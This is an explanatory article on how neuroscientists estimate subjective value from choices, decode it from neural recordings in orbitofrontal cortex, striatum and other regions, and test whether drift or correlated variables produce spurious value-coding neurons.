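# Decoding value from neural recordings and testing whether the brain uses it

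## How is value measured in choices and read from neural activity?

Subjective value is how much an option is worth to the individual choosing. The idea that people choose based on these values goes back to the eighteenth century. According to WashU Medicine, Daniel Bernoulli, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham suggested that people work out a value for each offer from factors such as its quantity, quality, cost and probability, then compare the values. Neuroscientists have since found neurons in many parts of the brain whose activity changes with how much an animal or a person wants something. They have most studied the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes.

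Experimenters can often use recordings of these neurons to predict how much an option is worth to the animal, which is called decoding. It is harder to determine whether the animal's brain uses the same activity to choose, because many things in a brain could rise and fall with value without playing any part in the choice. Decoding value and testing whether the brain uses it both require a numerical measure of value, which has to come from behaviour.

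### Inferring value from choices

Someone's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla shows which flavour they value more, but not how much more. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai argue in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (2011) that measuring this requires the person to trade one thing off against another. If the person is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate and two scoops of vanilla, the two offers have equal value. If we also assume that value is proportional to quantity, a scoop of chocolate is worth twice as much as a scoop of vanilla.

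Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad applied this logic to monkeys in an experiment published in 2006. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues reanalysed the recordings and described the procedure in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017). Each of two rhesus monkeys fixed its gaze on a point at the centre of a monitor. Two sets of coloured squares then appeared, one on either side. The colour stood for a kind of juice and the number of squares for the amount. After one to two seconds the central point vanished, and the monkey looked towards a target beside one of the offers. It held its gaze there for three quarters of a second and received that juice. The amounts changed from trial to trial, from zero drops up to a maximum of between 2 and 10 depending on the session, and the juices swapped sides unpredictably. By convention, A is the juice the animal prefers when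 the amounts are equal.

One session that Padoa Schioppa presented in *Choices, Values and Neurons* (2010), a lecture in Milan, set water against a low-sugar Kool-Aid. The monkey preferred water drop for drop but gave it up when the Kool-Aid offer was large enough, and the balance lay at 4.1 drops of Kool-Aid to one of water. To find that balance point, experimenters fit a curve to the choices of a whole session:

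P(choose B) = Φ(a0 + a1 log(qB/qA))

Here qA and qB are the quantities on offer and log is the natural logarithm. Φ is the cumulative function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability and converts zero into one half. Fitting the model means finding the values of a0 and a1 that best match what the animal did. The animal is indifferent where the probability is one half, which happens where a0 + a1 log(qB/qA) = 0. Solving for the quantity ratio gives the relative value:

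ρ = exp(−a0/a1)

The relative value, ρ, is the number of drops of B worth as much to the animal as one drop of A. The choice steepness, η = a1, describes how sharply choices shift from A to B as the ratio of B to A offered rises past ρ.

If a0 = −1.4 and a1 = 2, then ρ = exp(0.7), or about 2.0. At equal amounts the logarithm is zero, so the monkey picks B with probability Φ(−1.4), or on about 8% of trials. At three drops of B to one of A, the argument of Φ is about 0.80, and the monkey picks B on 79% of trials. Halving both parameters leaves the relative value at 2.0 but makes the monkey's choices less consistent. It then picks B on 24% of trials at equal amounts and on 65% at three to one.

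Rustichini and colleagues counted the trials on which a monkey took the offer that was worth less by the animal's own relative values. They found a mean of 8.7%, with sessions ranging from 0 to 23%. Most of these mistakes lost little value, since they tend to happen when the two offers are close in value. The animals' loss of value was about 0.05 on a scale where 0 means always taking the better offer and 1 means choosing at random.

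In 44 of the 208 sessions, the monkeys always made the same choice each time a given pair of offers appeared, so the fit gave no reliable steepness. Relative value also tends to rise over the course of a day, presumably as thirst fades, and monkeys tend to repeat the juice they chose on the previous trial. The form of the equation varies between studies too. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, which compares offers shown together with offers shown one after the other, also fits models in which choice depends on the difference between the two values instead of the log ratio, and replaces Φ with the similar logistic curve. Researchers who work with mice use the logistic version. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, two odours represent the juices, the strength of each odour represents the amount, and the equation has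 an extra term for a mouse's tendency to favour one side. "Value" in all this work means a quantity that a model extracts from choices, so a poor model would give a poor measure of value.

### The neurons in orbitofrontal cortex

After estimating values from choices, experimenters can look for neurons whose activity varies with those values. An electrode next to a neuron records its individual electrical impulses, or spikes, which experimenters count to get its firing rate. Calcium imaging uses a fluorescent indicator that brightens when a neuron is active. It can record hundreds of cells at once, but it measures the timing of spikes less precisely. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. It is the usual method in people because it needs no surgery.

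Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that human imaging often finds value-related activity closer to the midline than single-neuron recordings in monkeys do. They leave the reason open. The regions may not correspond exactly across species, and the monkeys have had long training. fMRI signals from central OFC are also often weak or distorted, so not finding value there is only weak evidence that it is absent. Averaging may hide value signals too, because some OFC neurons fire more as value rises and others fire less, and a voxel that mixed the two in equal parts could show almost no change.

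Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from 931 single neurons in area 13, in the central part of OFC. They divided each trial into seven time windows and treated the activity of one cell in one window as one "response", so a single neuron could contribute several. In 505 neurons (54%) firing varied with the pair of offers in at least one window, which gave 1,379 responses to explain. The experimenters then tested each response against a long list of candidates: the value of each juice on offer, the value of the chosen juice and of the rejected one, the total, difference and ratio of the two values, the number of drops, the identity of the chosen juice. Many candidates correlate with one another, and several could often account for the same response. Two selection procedures therefore looked for a small set of variables that covered as many responses as possible, and both arrived at the same set,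 which sorts the responses into three groups:

- Offer value responses (447) follow the value of one particular juice, whether or not the animal goes on to choose it.
- Chosen value responses (370) follow the value of whichever juice the animal chooses.
- Chosen juice responses (268), which earlier papers call taste responses, differ according to which of the two juices the animal chooses, whatever the amount.

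When a monkey with a ρ of 2 chooses between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, the offers are worth 2 and 3 in units of B. An offer value cell for juice A should fire at its rate for a value of 2 on every such trial. A chosen value cell should fire at its rate for a value of 3 when the monkey chooses B, and at its rate for a value of 2 on the occasional trial when it chooses A.

Padoa Schioppa's lecture describes a test of whether a chosen value cell follows value or the number of drops. He measured how steeply one such cell's firing rate changed with each extra drop of A when the monkey chose A, and with each extra drop of B when it chose B. If the cell follows value, a drop of A should change the firing rate ρ times as much as a drop of B. If it follows the number of drops, the ratio should be 1. The ratio of the two slopes was 3.0, give or take 1.4, and the relative value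 from the monkey's choices in that session was 3.2. The margin on a single cell is wide, but he made the same comparison across 817 chosen value responses.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that a neuron that followed the value of apple juice did so whether the juice was on the left or the right of the screen, and that the responses of chosen value cells did not depend on the direction of the eye movement. Kimmel et al. (2020) note that economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have posited separable representations for variables such as the initial valuation of an offer, the chosen action and the expected outcome. The division of neurons into groups still deserves some caution, because sorting each response by the variable that fits it best will produce groups even if the neurons vary continuously.

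Many studies have since found the same three groups, according to a research summary from Washington University in St. Louis, where Padoa-Schioppa has his laboratory. Researchers have also found value signals in other brain regions.

### Encoding models and decoders

The regressions that sorted those responses are encoding models. *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* defines an encoding model as one that predicts neural activity from features of the task. Here, it predicts a firing rate from a value. A decoder instead predicts the value from the activity of one or more neurons, often as a weighted sum of their firing rates. According to *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale*, decoding measures what information the activity contains, and encoding measures how the activity represents that information.

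A model can predict in the opposite direction from cause and effect. When someone listens to speech, sound causes brain activity, so an encoding model follows the causal order and a decoder reverses it. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* notes that when someone moves an arm, the activity drives the movement that the decoder predicts. Value fits neither case neatly. The experimenter controls the number of drops, but how much a drop is worth depends on the animal, and the experimenter learns this only from choices that the neurons may have helped produce.

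A decoder also needs to be tested on trials that weren't used to fit it. A decoder with one adjustable weight for each neuron or voxel can usually reproduce any set of values exactly once it has as many weights as trials, even if the values were shuffled at random. Having that many weights is common. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*, an fMRI study of how people see tilted lines, had 400 trials in each condition and between about 300 and 2,000 voxels, depending on the brain area. It used cross-validation, a standard remedy. The experimenters divided the 400 trials into 20 folds of 20, fitted the model on 19 folds, decoded the orientation of the lines in the remaining fold, and repeated this until every fold had served as the test. The same method works for recordings from neurons, and *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy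 to working memory demands* uses it with five folds to decode the location of a remembered stimulus.

Even a decoder that passes this test may fail under new conditions. In OFC, for example, offer value cells adapt to the range of values on offer, so their firing changes less with each extra unit of value when the range is wider. A cell might fire 5 spikes per second for an offer of nothing and 15 for the best offer of the session. If the best offer is worth 5, that offer produces 15 spikes per second. If the best offer is worth 10, an offer worth 5 produces only 10 spikes per second, and a decoder fitted in the narrower range would estimate its value at 2.5.

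In a second experiment, Rustichini and colleagues doubled or halved the range of one juice halfway through each of 220 sessions. If the monkeys had chosen by comparing firing rates without correcting for range adaptation, their relative values should have changed by a factor of two between the halves. Instead, the relative values barely changed, and the average ratio between the halves was 1.006. The researchers conclude that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation at a later stage, perhaps by adjusting the connections from offer value cells to the neurons they feed. The study assumes from the start that the decision depends on offer value cells, but choices would be just as steady if it did not.

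### Five claims about a value signal

In 2006 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad could not show that the neurons they had found drive choices, and eleven years later Rustichini and colleagues still listed a demonstration by electrical or optical stimulation as missing. The phrase "this region encodes value" can cover any of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Activity correlates with value. The firing of a neuron, or the signal in a voxel, varies with the value of an offer or of the chosen option, for whatever reason. A regression can show this.
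2. Value can be decoded. A rule fitted on some trials predicts value on others, so the information is there for an outside observer who has the recordings and the rule.
3. Later neurons read the signal out. If they do, chance fluctuations in the activity should go along with changes in choice even when the offers stay the same.
4. Behaviour needs the region. Silencing it should impair choices, though a region may be necessary for something other than the value information it carries.
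5. Changing the signal changes choice as predicted. Raising the activity that stands for the value of juice A should make the animal demand more of juice B in exchange, which means a higher ρ. A fall in η alone would show that the intervention had made choices noisier, and would leave open whether it had changed the value of anything.

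## In which brain regions can value be decoded?

The first two claims, that activity correlates with value and that a decoder can recover it, hold for much more of the brain than the OFC. Researchers have found value correlates in areas that process sights and sounds and in areas that prepare eye movements. In human brain scans, they have found them almost everywhere they have looked.

### Parietal and sensory areas

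In 1999 Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher reported value correlates in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of monkey parietal cortex whose neurons fire before eye movements. The neurons fired more before a movement if it would earn more juice or was more likely to earn any. In *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making* (2010), Rorie, Gao and colleagues studied how LIP combines value with what the animal sees. Their monkeys judged which way a visual pattern was moving and answered by looking at one of two targets. The rewards for the two answers were equal on some trials and unequal on others. Single neurons carried information about both the motion and the reward. But a larger reward also makes a monkey more likely to look at that target, so the activity of a neuron that only helped plan the eye movement would vary with value too.

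Primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, was a more surprising place to find reward signals. In 2006 Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear trained rats to expect water some time after a flash of light, and some neurons in this area began to fire in a way that marked when the water was due. In a 2008 fMRI study, John Serences found that responses in human visual cortex depended on how often a stimulus had recently led to a reward.

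Such signals can appear even when people are not choosing by value. *Value-driven attentional capture enhances distractor representations in early visual cortex* reports that fMRI responses in V2 and V3, the visual areas just after V1, varied with the reward history of stimuli that were irrelevant to the task. The change was specific to the stimulus's location, so a general rise in alertness would not explain it.

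In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy located eight visual and auditory areas in each participant's brain and tested whether activity there followed subjective value. They found separate value signals for sights and sounds only in these sensory areas. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower part of the frontal lobe near the midline, had a value signal common to sights and sounds.

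In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024) then looked for separate signals in OFC as well. They scanned 20 people choosing between two tones, two coloured checkerboards, or one of each. A reward was available on about a third of trials, and the more rewarding option changed from block to block. They estimated each option's value from its past rewards, giving the most weight to recent ones, and these estimates predicted 74% of choices in blocks left out of the fit. Activity followed value in auditory cortex, visual cortex, vmPFC, and lateral and posterior OFC, where sounds and sights had separate clusters. The separate signals disappeared in a control task with the same stimuli, in which participants were told whether to keep or switch their last choice, so differences between seeing and hearing can't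 account for them.

### Surveys of the whole brain

All of these experimenters chose their regions in advance. In 2011 Timothy Vickery, Marvin Chun and Daeyeol Lee instead searched the whole brain while people in a scanner played matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors against a computer. Using the pattern of activity across voxels, they could decode the outcomes of the games from nearly every structure in and beneath the cortex, but the players' choices from only a limited set. The psychologist Kent Berridge suggested in the Yale Daily News that some of the signals might have come from players dwelling on how a win or a loss felt, or recalling such feelings from the past. Decoding whether a player won also doesn't measure how much the player valued winning.

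LoFaro, Gueguen and colleagues (2025), in *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value*, did estimate subjective value, and did so for each person. They scanned 33 people in treatment for opioid addiction and 27 comparison participants. On each trial the participant chose between a certain $5 and a lottery that paid either nothing or an amount between $4 and $66. In half of the lotteries the chance of winning was known, and in the other half part of the information about it was hidden. The researchers modelled the subjective value of an option as

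SV = [p − β(A/2)] × v^α

where v is the amount, p is the probability of winning it, and A is the fraction of the information that is hidden. The exponent α measures tolerance for known risk, and β measures dislike of hidden odds. The typical participant had an α of about 0.6. With that exponent, the certain $5 has a value of 5^0.6, or 2.63. An even chance of $14 has a value of 0.5 × 14^0.6, or 2.44, so the participant should usually refuse it, although it pays $7 on average. An even chance of $20 has a value of 3.02 and is worth taking.

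LoFaro and colleagues trained cross-validated decoders to distinguish each person's high-value lottery trials from their low-value ones in each of 216 parcels covering the cortex and the structures beneath it. Across all participants, decoding beat chance in 87% of parcels, or about 187, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. False positives alone would account for about 11. At the stricter threshold of p < 0.001, 66% of parcels still passed. No large-scale brain network stood out. Fewer parcels passed among people with opioid addiction (69%) than in the comparison group (82%).

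An analysis of average activity across the whole brain gave a very different map. Only one cluster, in the posterior cingulate cortex near the back of the midline, remained significant after correction for the number of places tested. Some of this difference arises because a pattern decoder can use any reliable difference between the two kinds of trial, including voxels that rise with value sitting beside voxels that fall. The decoder can also use things that accompany value. LoFaro and colleagues acknowledge that valuable options attract more attention and that their design may not separate value from attention. Value was also linked to choice, because the alternative was always $5 and participants were likely to choose a high-value lottery over it.

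*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed single neurons instead. It combined electrode recordings from 139 mice, made by 12 laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory, and its main analyses cover 62,857 neurons in 201 regions. A mouse saw a patch appear on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned a little water, and a wrong one led to a burst of noise and a delay.

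The researchers analysed four variables: stimulus side, choice direction, feedback and wheel movement. With the other task variables held constant, the activity of 0.5% of neurons varied with stimulus side and that of 4% varied with the upcoming choice. A decoder could recover wheel speed from 163 of the 201 regions. In nearly all regions, a decoder could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials, often almost perfectly.

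None of these variables is subjective value. Every correct turn earned the same three microlitres of water, so the mice's choices can't show how much they valued one reward relative to another. Feedback comes closest, but mice also lick when they receive water. On rewarded trials, activity in many regions oscillated about ten times a second, closely following the licking, and Meshulam and colleagues suggest that movement contributed more than the reward itself. One remedy they propose is to record during the same licking movements once the mouse is sated and values the water less.

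The signals were also small. Reward delivery explained more of the variance in the neurons' activity than any other variable in the researchers' encoding model, but still less than 1% on average. Decoders can work well with signals this weak because they combine many neurons.

### Prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum

Studies that focus on a few regions can compare their value signals more closely. Cavanagh, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Autocorrelation structure at rest predicts value correlates of single neurons*, analysed recordings from macaques choosing between options with different benefits and costs. The recordings covered 214 neurons in OFC, 333 in the anterior cingulate cortex and 310 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. For each neuron, they calculated how much of the variation in firing was explained by the value of the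 chosen option, beyond what the model's other variables explained. During the choice, this signal did not differ significantly between the three areas. When the reward arrived, it was stronger in OFC than in the other two.

Cavanagh and colleagues suggest that the value signal during choice could be a by-product of reaching a decision. In the network models they favour, groups of neurons accumulate evidence for each option until one group wins. A more valuable option speeds this up. If an experimenter measures firing at a fixed moment, say 200 milliseconds after the offers appear, the winning group will be further ahead on high-value trials. Its firing will therefore correlate with chosen value even though no neuron's function is to represent that value.

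This account predicts stronger chosen value correlates in neurons suited to slow accumulation. The researchers measured how long each neuron's firing rate stayed stable while the monkey rested between trials, which they could do for 446 of the 857 cells. Neurons with more stable firing did have stronger chosen value correlates during the choice, but the rank correlation was only 0.15, so most of the variation between neurons comes from something else.

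The ventral striatum lies deep in the brain and receives input from OFC. Nejime, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, recorded 125 neurons there in two macaques. Six pictures stood for six amounts of liquid, from 0.12 to 0.42 millilitres. The monkey saw one picture and could accept it by releasing a button. If it kept the button pressed, it had to accept whichever picture came next. During at least part of the trial, the value of the first picture explained the firing better than the monkey's decision did in 42 neurons, the decision explained it better in 56, and 81 had an intermediate signal. The groups overlap because many neurons switched from one kind of signal to another during the trial.

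Nejime and colleagues concede that the task could not separate different kinds of value. The signal might have represented the value of an action, the value of the chosen option or something else. They also could not tell whether the later signal represented choosing the picture or choosing to release the button, because taking the first picture always meant releasing the button.

### Broadcast, parallel computation and feedback

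There are three main explanations for finding value in so many brain regions. The first is that one region, or a small group, computes value and sends it to other regions. OFC could evaluate an offer and send the result to visual cortex to direct attention, to the striatum to help select an action, and to memory areas to help with learning. Nejime and colleagues suggest that the ventral striatum signals in their own data might come partly from OFC or the amygdala, which both send connections there.

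Alternatively, many regions could compute value in parallel, each from its own inputs. Visual cortex might learn which sights have been followed by reward, and auditory cortex might do the same for sounds. The similar signals in the three prefrontal areas could be explained equally well by a broadcast or by each area accumulating evidence independently.

The third explanation is feedback. Once the animal has made a choice, or is close to making one, signals about the chosen option could travel back to regions that played no part in choosing it. These signals might keep attention on that option or prepare the brain to learn from the outcome. Feedback explains chosen value signals well, because a neuron can't fully reflect the value of the chosen option until the choice is at least under way. It explains offer value cells less well, because their firing doesn't depend on the choice.

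A brain could use all three arrangements at once. When Dang and colleagues modelled how regions influenced one another, signals in the best model travelled in both directions between sensory cortex, OFC and vmPFC. Meshulam and colleagues used Granger analysis, which tests whether one area's past activity improves predictions of another area's activity, and most of the links they found also ran both ways. Value in visual cortex could therefore begin as a learned response to a stimulus, travel to OFC, and return in a form that depends on the choice.

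### What timing can decide

The order in which signals appear can rule out some of these possibilities. A signal that first appears after the animal has committed to a choice can't have caused it. And if value appears in one region before it appears in a second, the first region can't have received it from the second.

Timing is most informative when anatomists already know the route a signal takes. In the mouse recordings, information about which side the stimulus was on appeared in an order that matches the known visual pathway. It reached the visual part of the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, at about 34 milliseconds, primary visual cortex at 42, a higher visual area at 78, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain at about 100 to 120.

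Value signals tend to appear after the brain's first response to a stimulus. *Previously Reward-Associated Stimuli Capture Spatial Attention* used magnetoencephalography, which tracks the magnetic fields of brain activity millisecond by millisecond. People first learned that certain stimuli brought rewards, then saw them again when no reward was available. The learned value affected activity in visual and parietal cortex from about 260 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, but did not change signs of processing before about 200 milliseconds. *Visual Neurons in the Superior Colliculus Discriminate Many Objects* studied three monkeys and found that neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps direct the eyes, fired more for objects with a history of good rewards. The difference began only after the initial visual response had peaked.

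Both delays are consistent with value reaching these areas from elsewhere after a first wave of purely visual activity, or with a local computation that takes time. Neither delay shows that the signal came after a choice, and participants in the magnetoencephalography experiment weren't choosing by value.

In the ventral striatum, signals that mainly tracked value appeared first, followed by signals intermediate between value and decision, then signals that mainly tracked the decision. Many of the decision signals began before the monkey released the button. This order is evidence against the idea that the early value signal was only feedback from a finished choice, unless another region had already made the choice. It doesn't show that the striatum computed the value.

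Even if one region clearly responds before another, it may not be driving the other, because a third region could send signals to both, reaching one sooner. Granger analysis has the same weakness if the third region wasn't recorded. Simultaneous signals are also hard to interpret. After the first responses to feedback, most regions in the mouse recordings had roughly similar latencies, which Meshulam and colleagues take to suggest a common signal broadcast across the brain. However, the click of the water valve, the burst of noise and the start of licking would also affect many regions at nearly the same time.

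Measuring latency can create a false order between regions. Meshulam and colleagues define latency as the moment when the difference between two conditions first reaches 70% of its maximum. If the signals in two regions start together and rise steadily, but one peaks after 100 milliseconds and the other after 200, their latencies will be 70 and 140 milliseconds. Weak signals also take longer to stand out from noise. fMRI can hardly show which region responds first, since blood flow responds over seconds and LoFaro and colleagues took one brain image per second.

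Finally, the brain may have computed the value on earlier trials. If an animal has seen an object many times, the object's value may already be stored in the connections that carry the visual signal. An early value signal would then show where the brain had stored the value, but give little evidence of where the brain first computed it.

### Can decoding find the region that computes value?

Value could be decoded from about 187 of LoFaro and colleagues' 216 parcels, so successful decoding can't by itself identify the region that computes value. Suppose that exactly one parcel computed value and that decoding from it was certain to succeed. A parcel picked at random from all 216 would have a 1 in 216 chance of being that parcel, and one picked from those where decoding succeeded would have about a 1 in 187 chance. Successful decoding from OFC, taken alone, would be about as informative as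 successful decoding from auditory cortex.

The region with the highest decoding accuracy isn't necessarily the one that produces the value signal. Accuracy depends on how many voxels or neurons the decoder has, how noisy they are and how they are arranged. LoFaro and colleagues urge caution in comparing their subcortical parcels with the rest because those parcels were smaller. Value could well be easier to decode from a region that receives a copy of the signal than from the region that produced it.

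More demanding comparisons can help distinguish between areas. OFC has a stronger signal than two other areas when the reward arrives, although all three looked the same during the choice. This suggests that OFC helps link choices with their outcomes, but the evidence is still correlational. LIP neurons have been a model system for research on decisions for years, yet *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* (Huk and Meister, 2012) argues that demonstrating correlates there leaves basic questions about the computation unanswered.

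One reply is that value could emerge from exchanges among many areas, each with part of the information, rather than from a single region. If so, we should expect to decode it from many regions. LoFaro and colleagues suggest that spreading value across the brain might protect it from noise and help the brain combine it with perception and other functions. Meshulam and colleagues argue that their recordings rule out models in which only a few brain systems support a given behaviour.

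It is plausible that many regions compute value together, but decoding supports this view no better than the view that one region broadcasts value to the others. A value signal that began in OFC and spread everywhere would produce the same map, as would a signal that spread only after the choice. Meshulam and colleagues say they can't determine from their data whether the different systems make specific contributions to a decision, and silencing some regions with strong decision signals has had little effect on behaviour. The two views predict different effects of silencing a region. If one region broadcasts value, silencing it should remove the value signal from the regions it supplies, whereas if many regions compute value together, the others should keep much of the signal.

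## What besides value can make a neuron look value-coding?

Some of the neurons in these surveys may not follow value at all. A neuron can pass a test for value because its firing drifted during the session, or because it follows something that usually changes along with value, such as attention, movement speed or the choice itself. Better statistics can deal with drift, but separating value from these other variables takes a task in which value changes independently of them.

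### Two slow series can correlate by chance

The usual tests of a correlation assume that trials are independent, but trials from one session seldom are. The animal grows tired and less thirsty, and the electrode shifts slightly in the tissue, so a neuron's recorded firing on one trial resembles its firing on the trial before. Values that an animal learns from experience also change slowly.

Suppose a session has 100 trials, and the value of one option steps up after trial 50. A neuron that has nothing to do with the task fires four spikes on each trial until the electrode moves after trial 60, and six from then on. The two series have a correlation of 0.82. With 100 independent trials, any correlation beyond about 0.2 in either direction would be significant at the 5% level. The neuron would pass this threshold if its firing stepped up or down after any trial from 4 to 96, which is 93 of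 the 99 possible moments. The test is misleading here because it assumes the trials are independent, when each series changes only once. Real spike counts are noisier, which would weaken the correlation but not remove the problem. If the experimenter had instead drawn the value at random on every trial, the neuron would pass the test only about 5% of the time.

The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 demonstration in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

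Cross-validation does not stop slow drift in firing from looking like value coding. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated sessions of 200 trials with ten drifting neurons and a behavioural variable unrelated to any of them. When he tested a decoder of that variable on randomly chosen trials, it beat chance in every simulation, because each test trial was surrounded by training trials with nearly the same firing. When he tested it on unbroken stretches of trials instead, it still beat chance in 54% of simulations if the variable switched between blocks, and in 92% if it drifted continuously.

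### False value neurons in the striatum

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that drift could seriously undermine the widely accepted finding that some neurons in the striatum follow action values. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action, such as turning left. Several prominent studies had reported that 10% to 40% of striatal neurons follow action values, depending on how strict the test was.

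Researchers usually estimate action values with a learning model. After each choice, the model updates the value Q of the chosen action:

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α[R(t) − Q(t)]

Here R is 1 if the animal received a reward and 0 if it didn't, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, a reward raises a value of 0.50 to 0.55. Nine tenths of the old value carries over to the next trial, so the series changes slowly. The probability of choosing action 1 then depends on the difference between the two values:

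P(choose 1) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(Q1 − Q2)])

A larger β makes the animal follow the better option more consistently. With β = 2.5 and values of 0.9 and 0.5, it chooses action 1 on 73% of trials.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal that learned this way through four blocks of trials, each with its own pair of reward probabilities. They used a standard test that regresses a neuron's spike counts on both action values and classifies it as an action-value neuron if exactly one of them is significant. Two tests at the 5% level should produce just under 10% false positives. They applied the method to neurons built to follow an action value, simulated neurons whose firing wandered at random, and real recordings paired with the values from unrelated simulated sessions.

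| Neurons | Real link to the values tested? | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated action-value neurons | Yes | 42% |
| Simulated randomly drifting neurons | No | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey doing another task | No | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | No | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats in a learning task | No | 43% |

The test could not distinguish neurons that followed value from neurons whose activity drifted. Doubling the number of blocks didn't help, because the test assumes that every extra trial adds independent evidence, so a longer session lowers the threshold for significance.

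One remedy is session permutation. If a neuron follows an action value, its activity should match the values from its own session better than those from other sessions. The experimenter regresses the neuron's spike counts on the values from many other sessions and uses the results to set the significance threshold. In the simulations, this reduced false positives among drifting neurons to about the expected 10%, but it detected only 29% of the real action-value neurons.

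Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then reanalysed Makoto Ito and Kenji Doya's recordings of 214 neurons in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum, and the neighbouring ventral pallidum. The standard regression, at the stricter 1% level, classified 32% of them as action-value neurons. With session permutation, the figure fell to 3.6%, compared with about 2% expected by chance. The paper's reviewers cautioned that a test that misses seven in ten real cases could easily miss a modest signal, and that Ito and Doya had themselves described action-value coding in these areas as low. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein couldn't test the dorsal striatum, where other laboratories had reported more action-value coding, because the raw data weren't public. They concluded that the evidence for action values in the striatum was inadequate, but did not claim that the striatum has none.

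### Value or the probability of choosing?

Even without drift, a neuron might follow the animal's policy, which is the animal's probability of choosing each action. An animal can learn a good policy without estimating any action's value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated one such learning rule, in which a single number W sets the probability of choosing action 1. W rises when action 1 brings a reward or action 2 fails to, and falls in the opposite cases. The simulated animal comes to prefer the better action without ever computing how much reward either one brings. An experimenter can still fit the Q-learning model to its choices and extract two "action values".

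The standard test classified 38% of simulated policy neurons as action-value neurons. Policy rises with one action's value and falls with the other's, so a policy neuron should correlate with both values. But spike counts are noisy, so the test can miss either correlation. If it has an independent 30% chance of detecting each one, it will detect both in 9% of policy neurons and exactly one in 42%. It treats the missed correlation as absent, and so classifies that 42% as action-value neurons. Adding the animal's choice to the regression barely helped, leaving 36% misclassified.

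A better task holds the policy constant while the values change. If choices depend on the difference between two values, an animal should choose the same way when the reward probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5 as when they are 0.5 and 0.9. Firing should then differ between the two cases in an action-value neuron but not in a policy neuron. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose signalling each pair of probabilities with a colour, mixing the pairs at random from trial to trial, and analysing the neurons once the animal has learned what the colours mean. Random mixing also removes the drift problem if the experimenter tests neurons against the true reward probabilities rather than values estimated from behaviour, which would still change slowly. In simulations of this design, the analysis classified 32% of action-value neurons, 5% of policy neurons and fewer than 1% of drifting neurons as following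 an action value.

The right comparison depends on how the animal chooses. One reviewer of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein noted that some animals seem to respond to the ratio of two values. For such an animal, 0.1 against 0.5 is a very different choice from 0.5 against 0.9, so the experimenter would need pairs with equal ratios, such as 8 against 2 and 4 against 1.

### The reply from the 2021 reanalysis

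Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, answered with recordings from eight areas of the rat brain, collected over 383 sessions. The rats chose between the two arms of a maze for water. Each session had four blocks of about 40 trials, with reward probabilities such as 72% on one side and 12% on the other. The researchers analysed the last two seconds before a rat could set off towards an arm, using four tests:

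- Session permutation paired each neuron's activity with behaviour from other sessions.
- The pseudosession test paired it with behaviour simulated by a learning model that the researchers had fitted to the same rat.
- Fourier phase randomisation kept the real behaviour and scrambled the neuron's activity. It splits a series of spike counts into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. The slow fluctuations remain as strong as before but occur at different times.
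- An adjusted version of the Fourier test also preserved the neuron's original distribution of spike counts.

On every test except session permutation, significantly more neurons than expected by chance followed action values in the dorsomedial and ventral striatum, OFC, anterior cingulate cortex, medial prefrontal cortex, secondary motor cortex and hippocampus, but not in the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found fewer such neurons, but still a significant number in several areas, including parts of the striatum, OFC and the hippocampus. Around the time of the outcome, all four tests found chosen-value signals in all eight areas.

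Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation was too strict for their experiment. The better arm switched sides at every block, and the blocks were of similar length. Two sessions that began with the better arm on the same side therefore had similar action values throughout, and two that began with it on opposite sides had nearly opposite values. A neuron that really followed value would correlate strongly, positively or negatively, with the values from many other sessions, so its correlation with the values from its own session would hardly stand out.

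Session permutation can also produce false positives. Harris points out that if recording quality and the animal's performance both deteriorate over several days, neural activity will match behaviour from the same day for that reason alone. He recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings of activity with behaviour. Unless the experimenter can record the same neurons every day, the method can show only that the population as a whole is related to behaviour, not which neurons are responsible.

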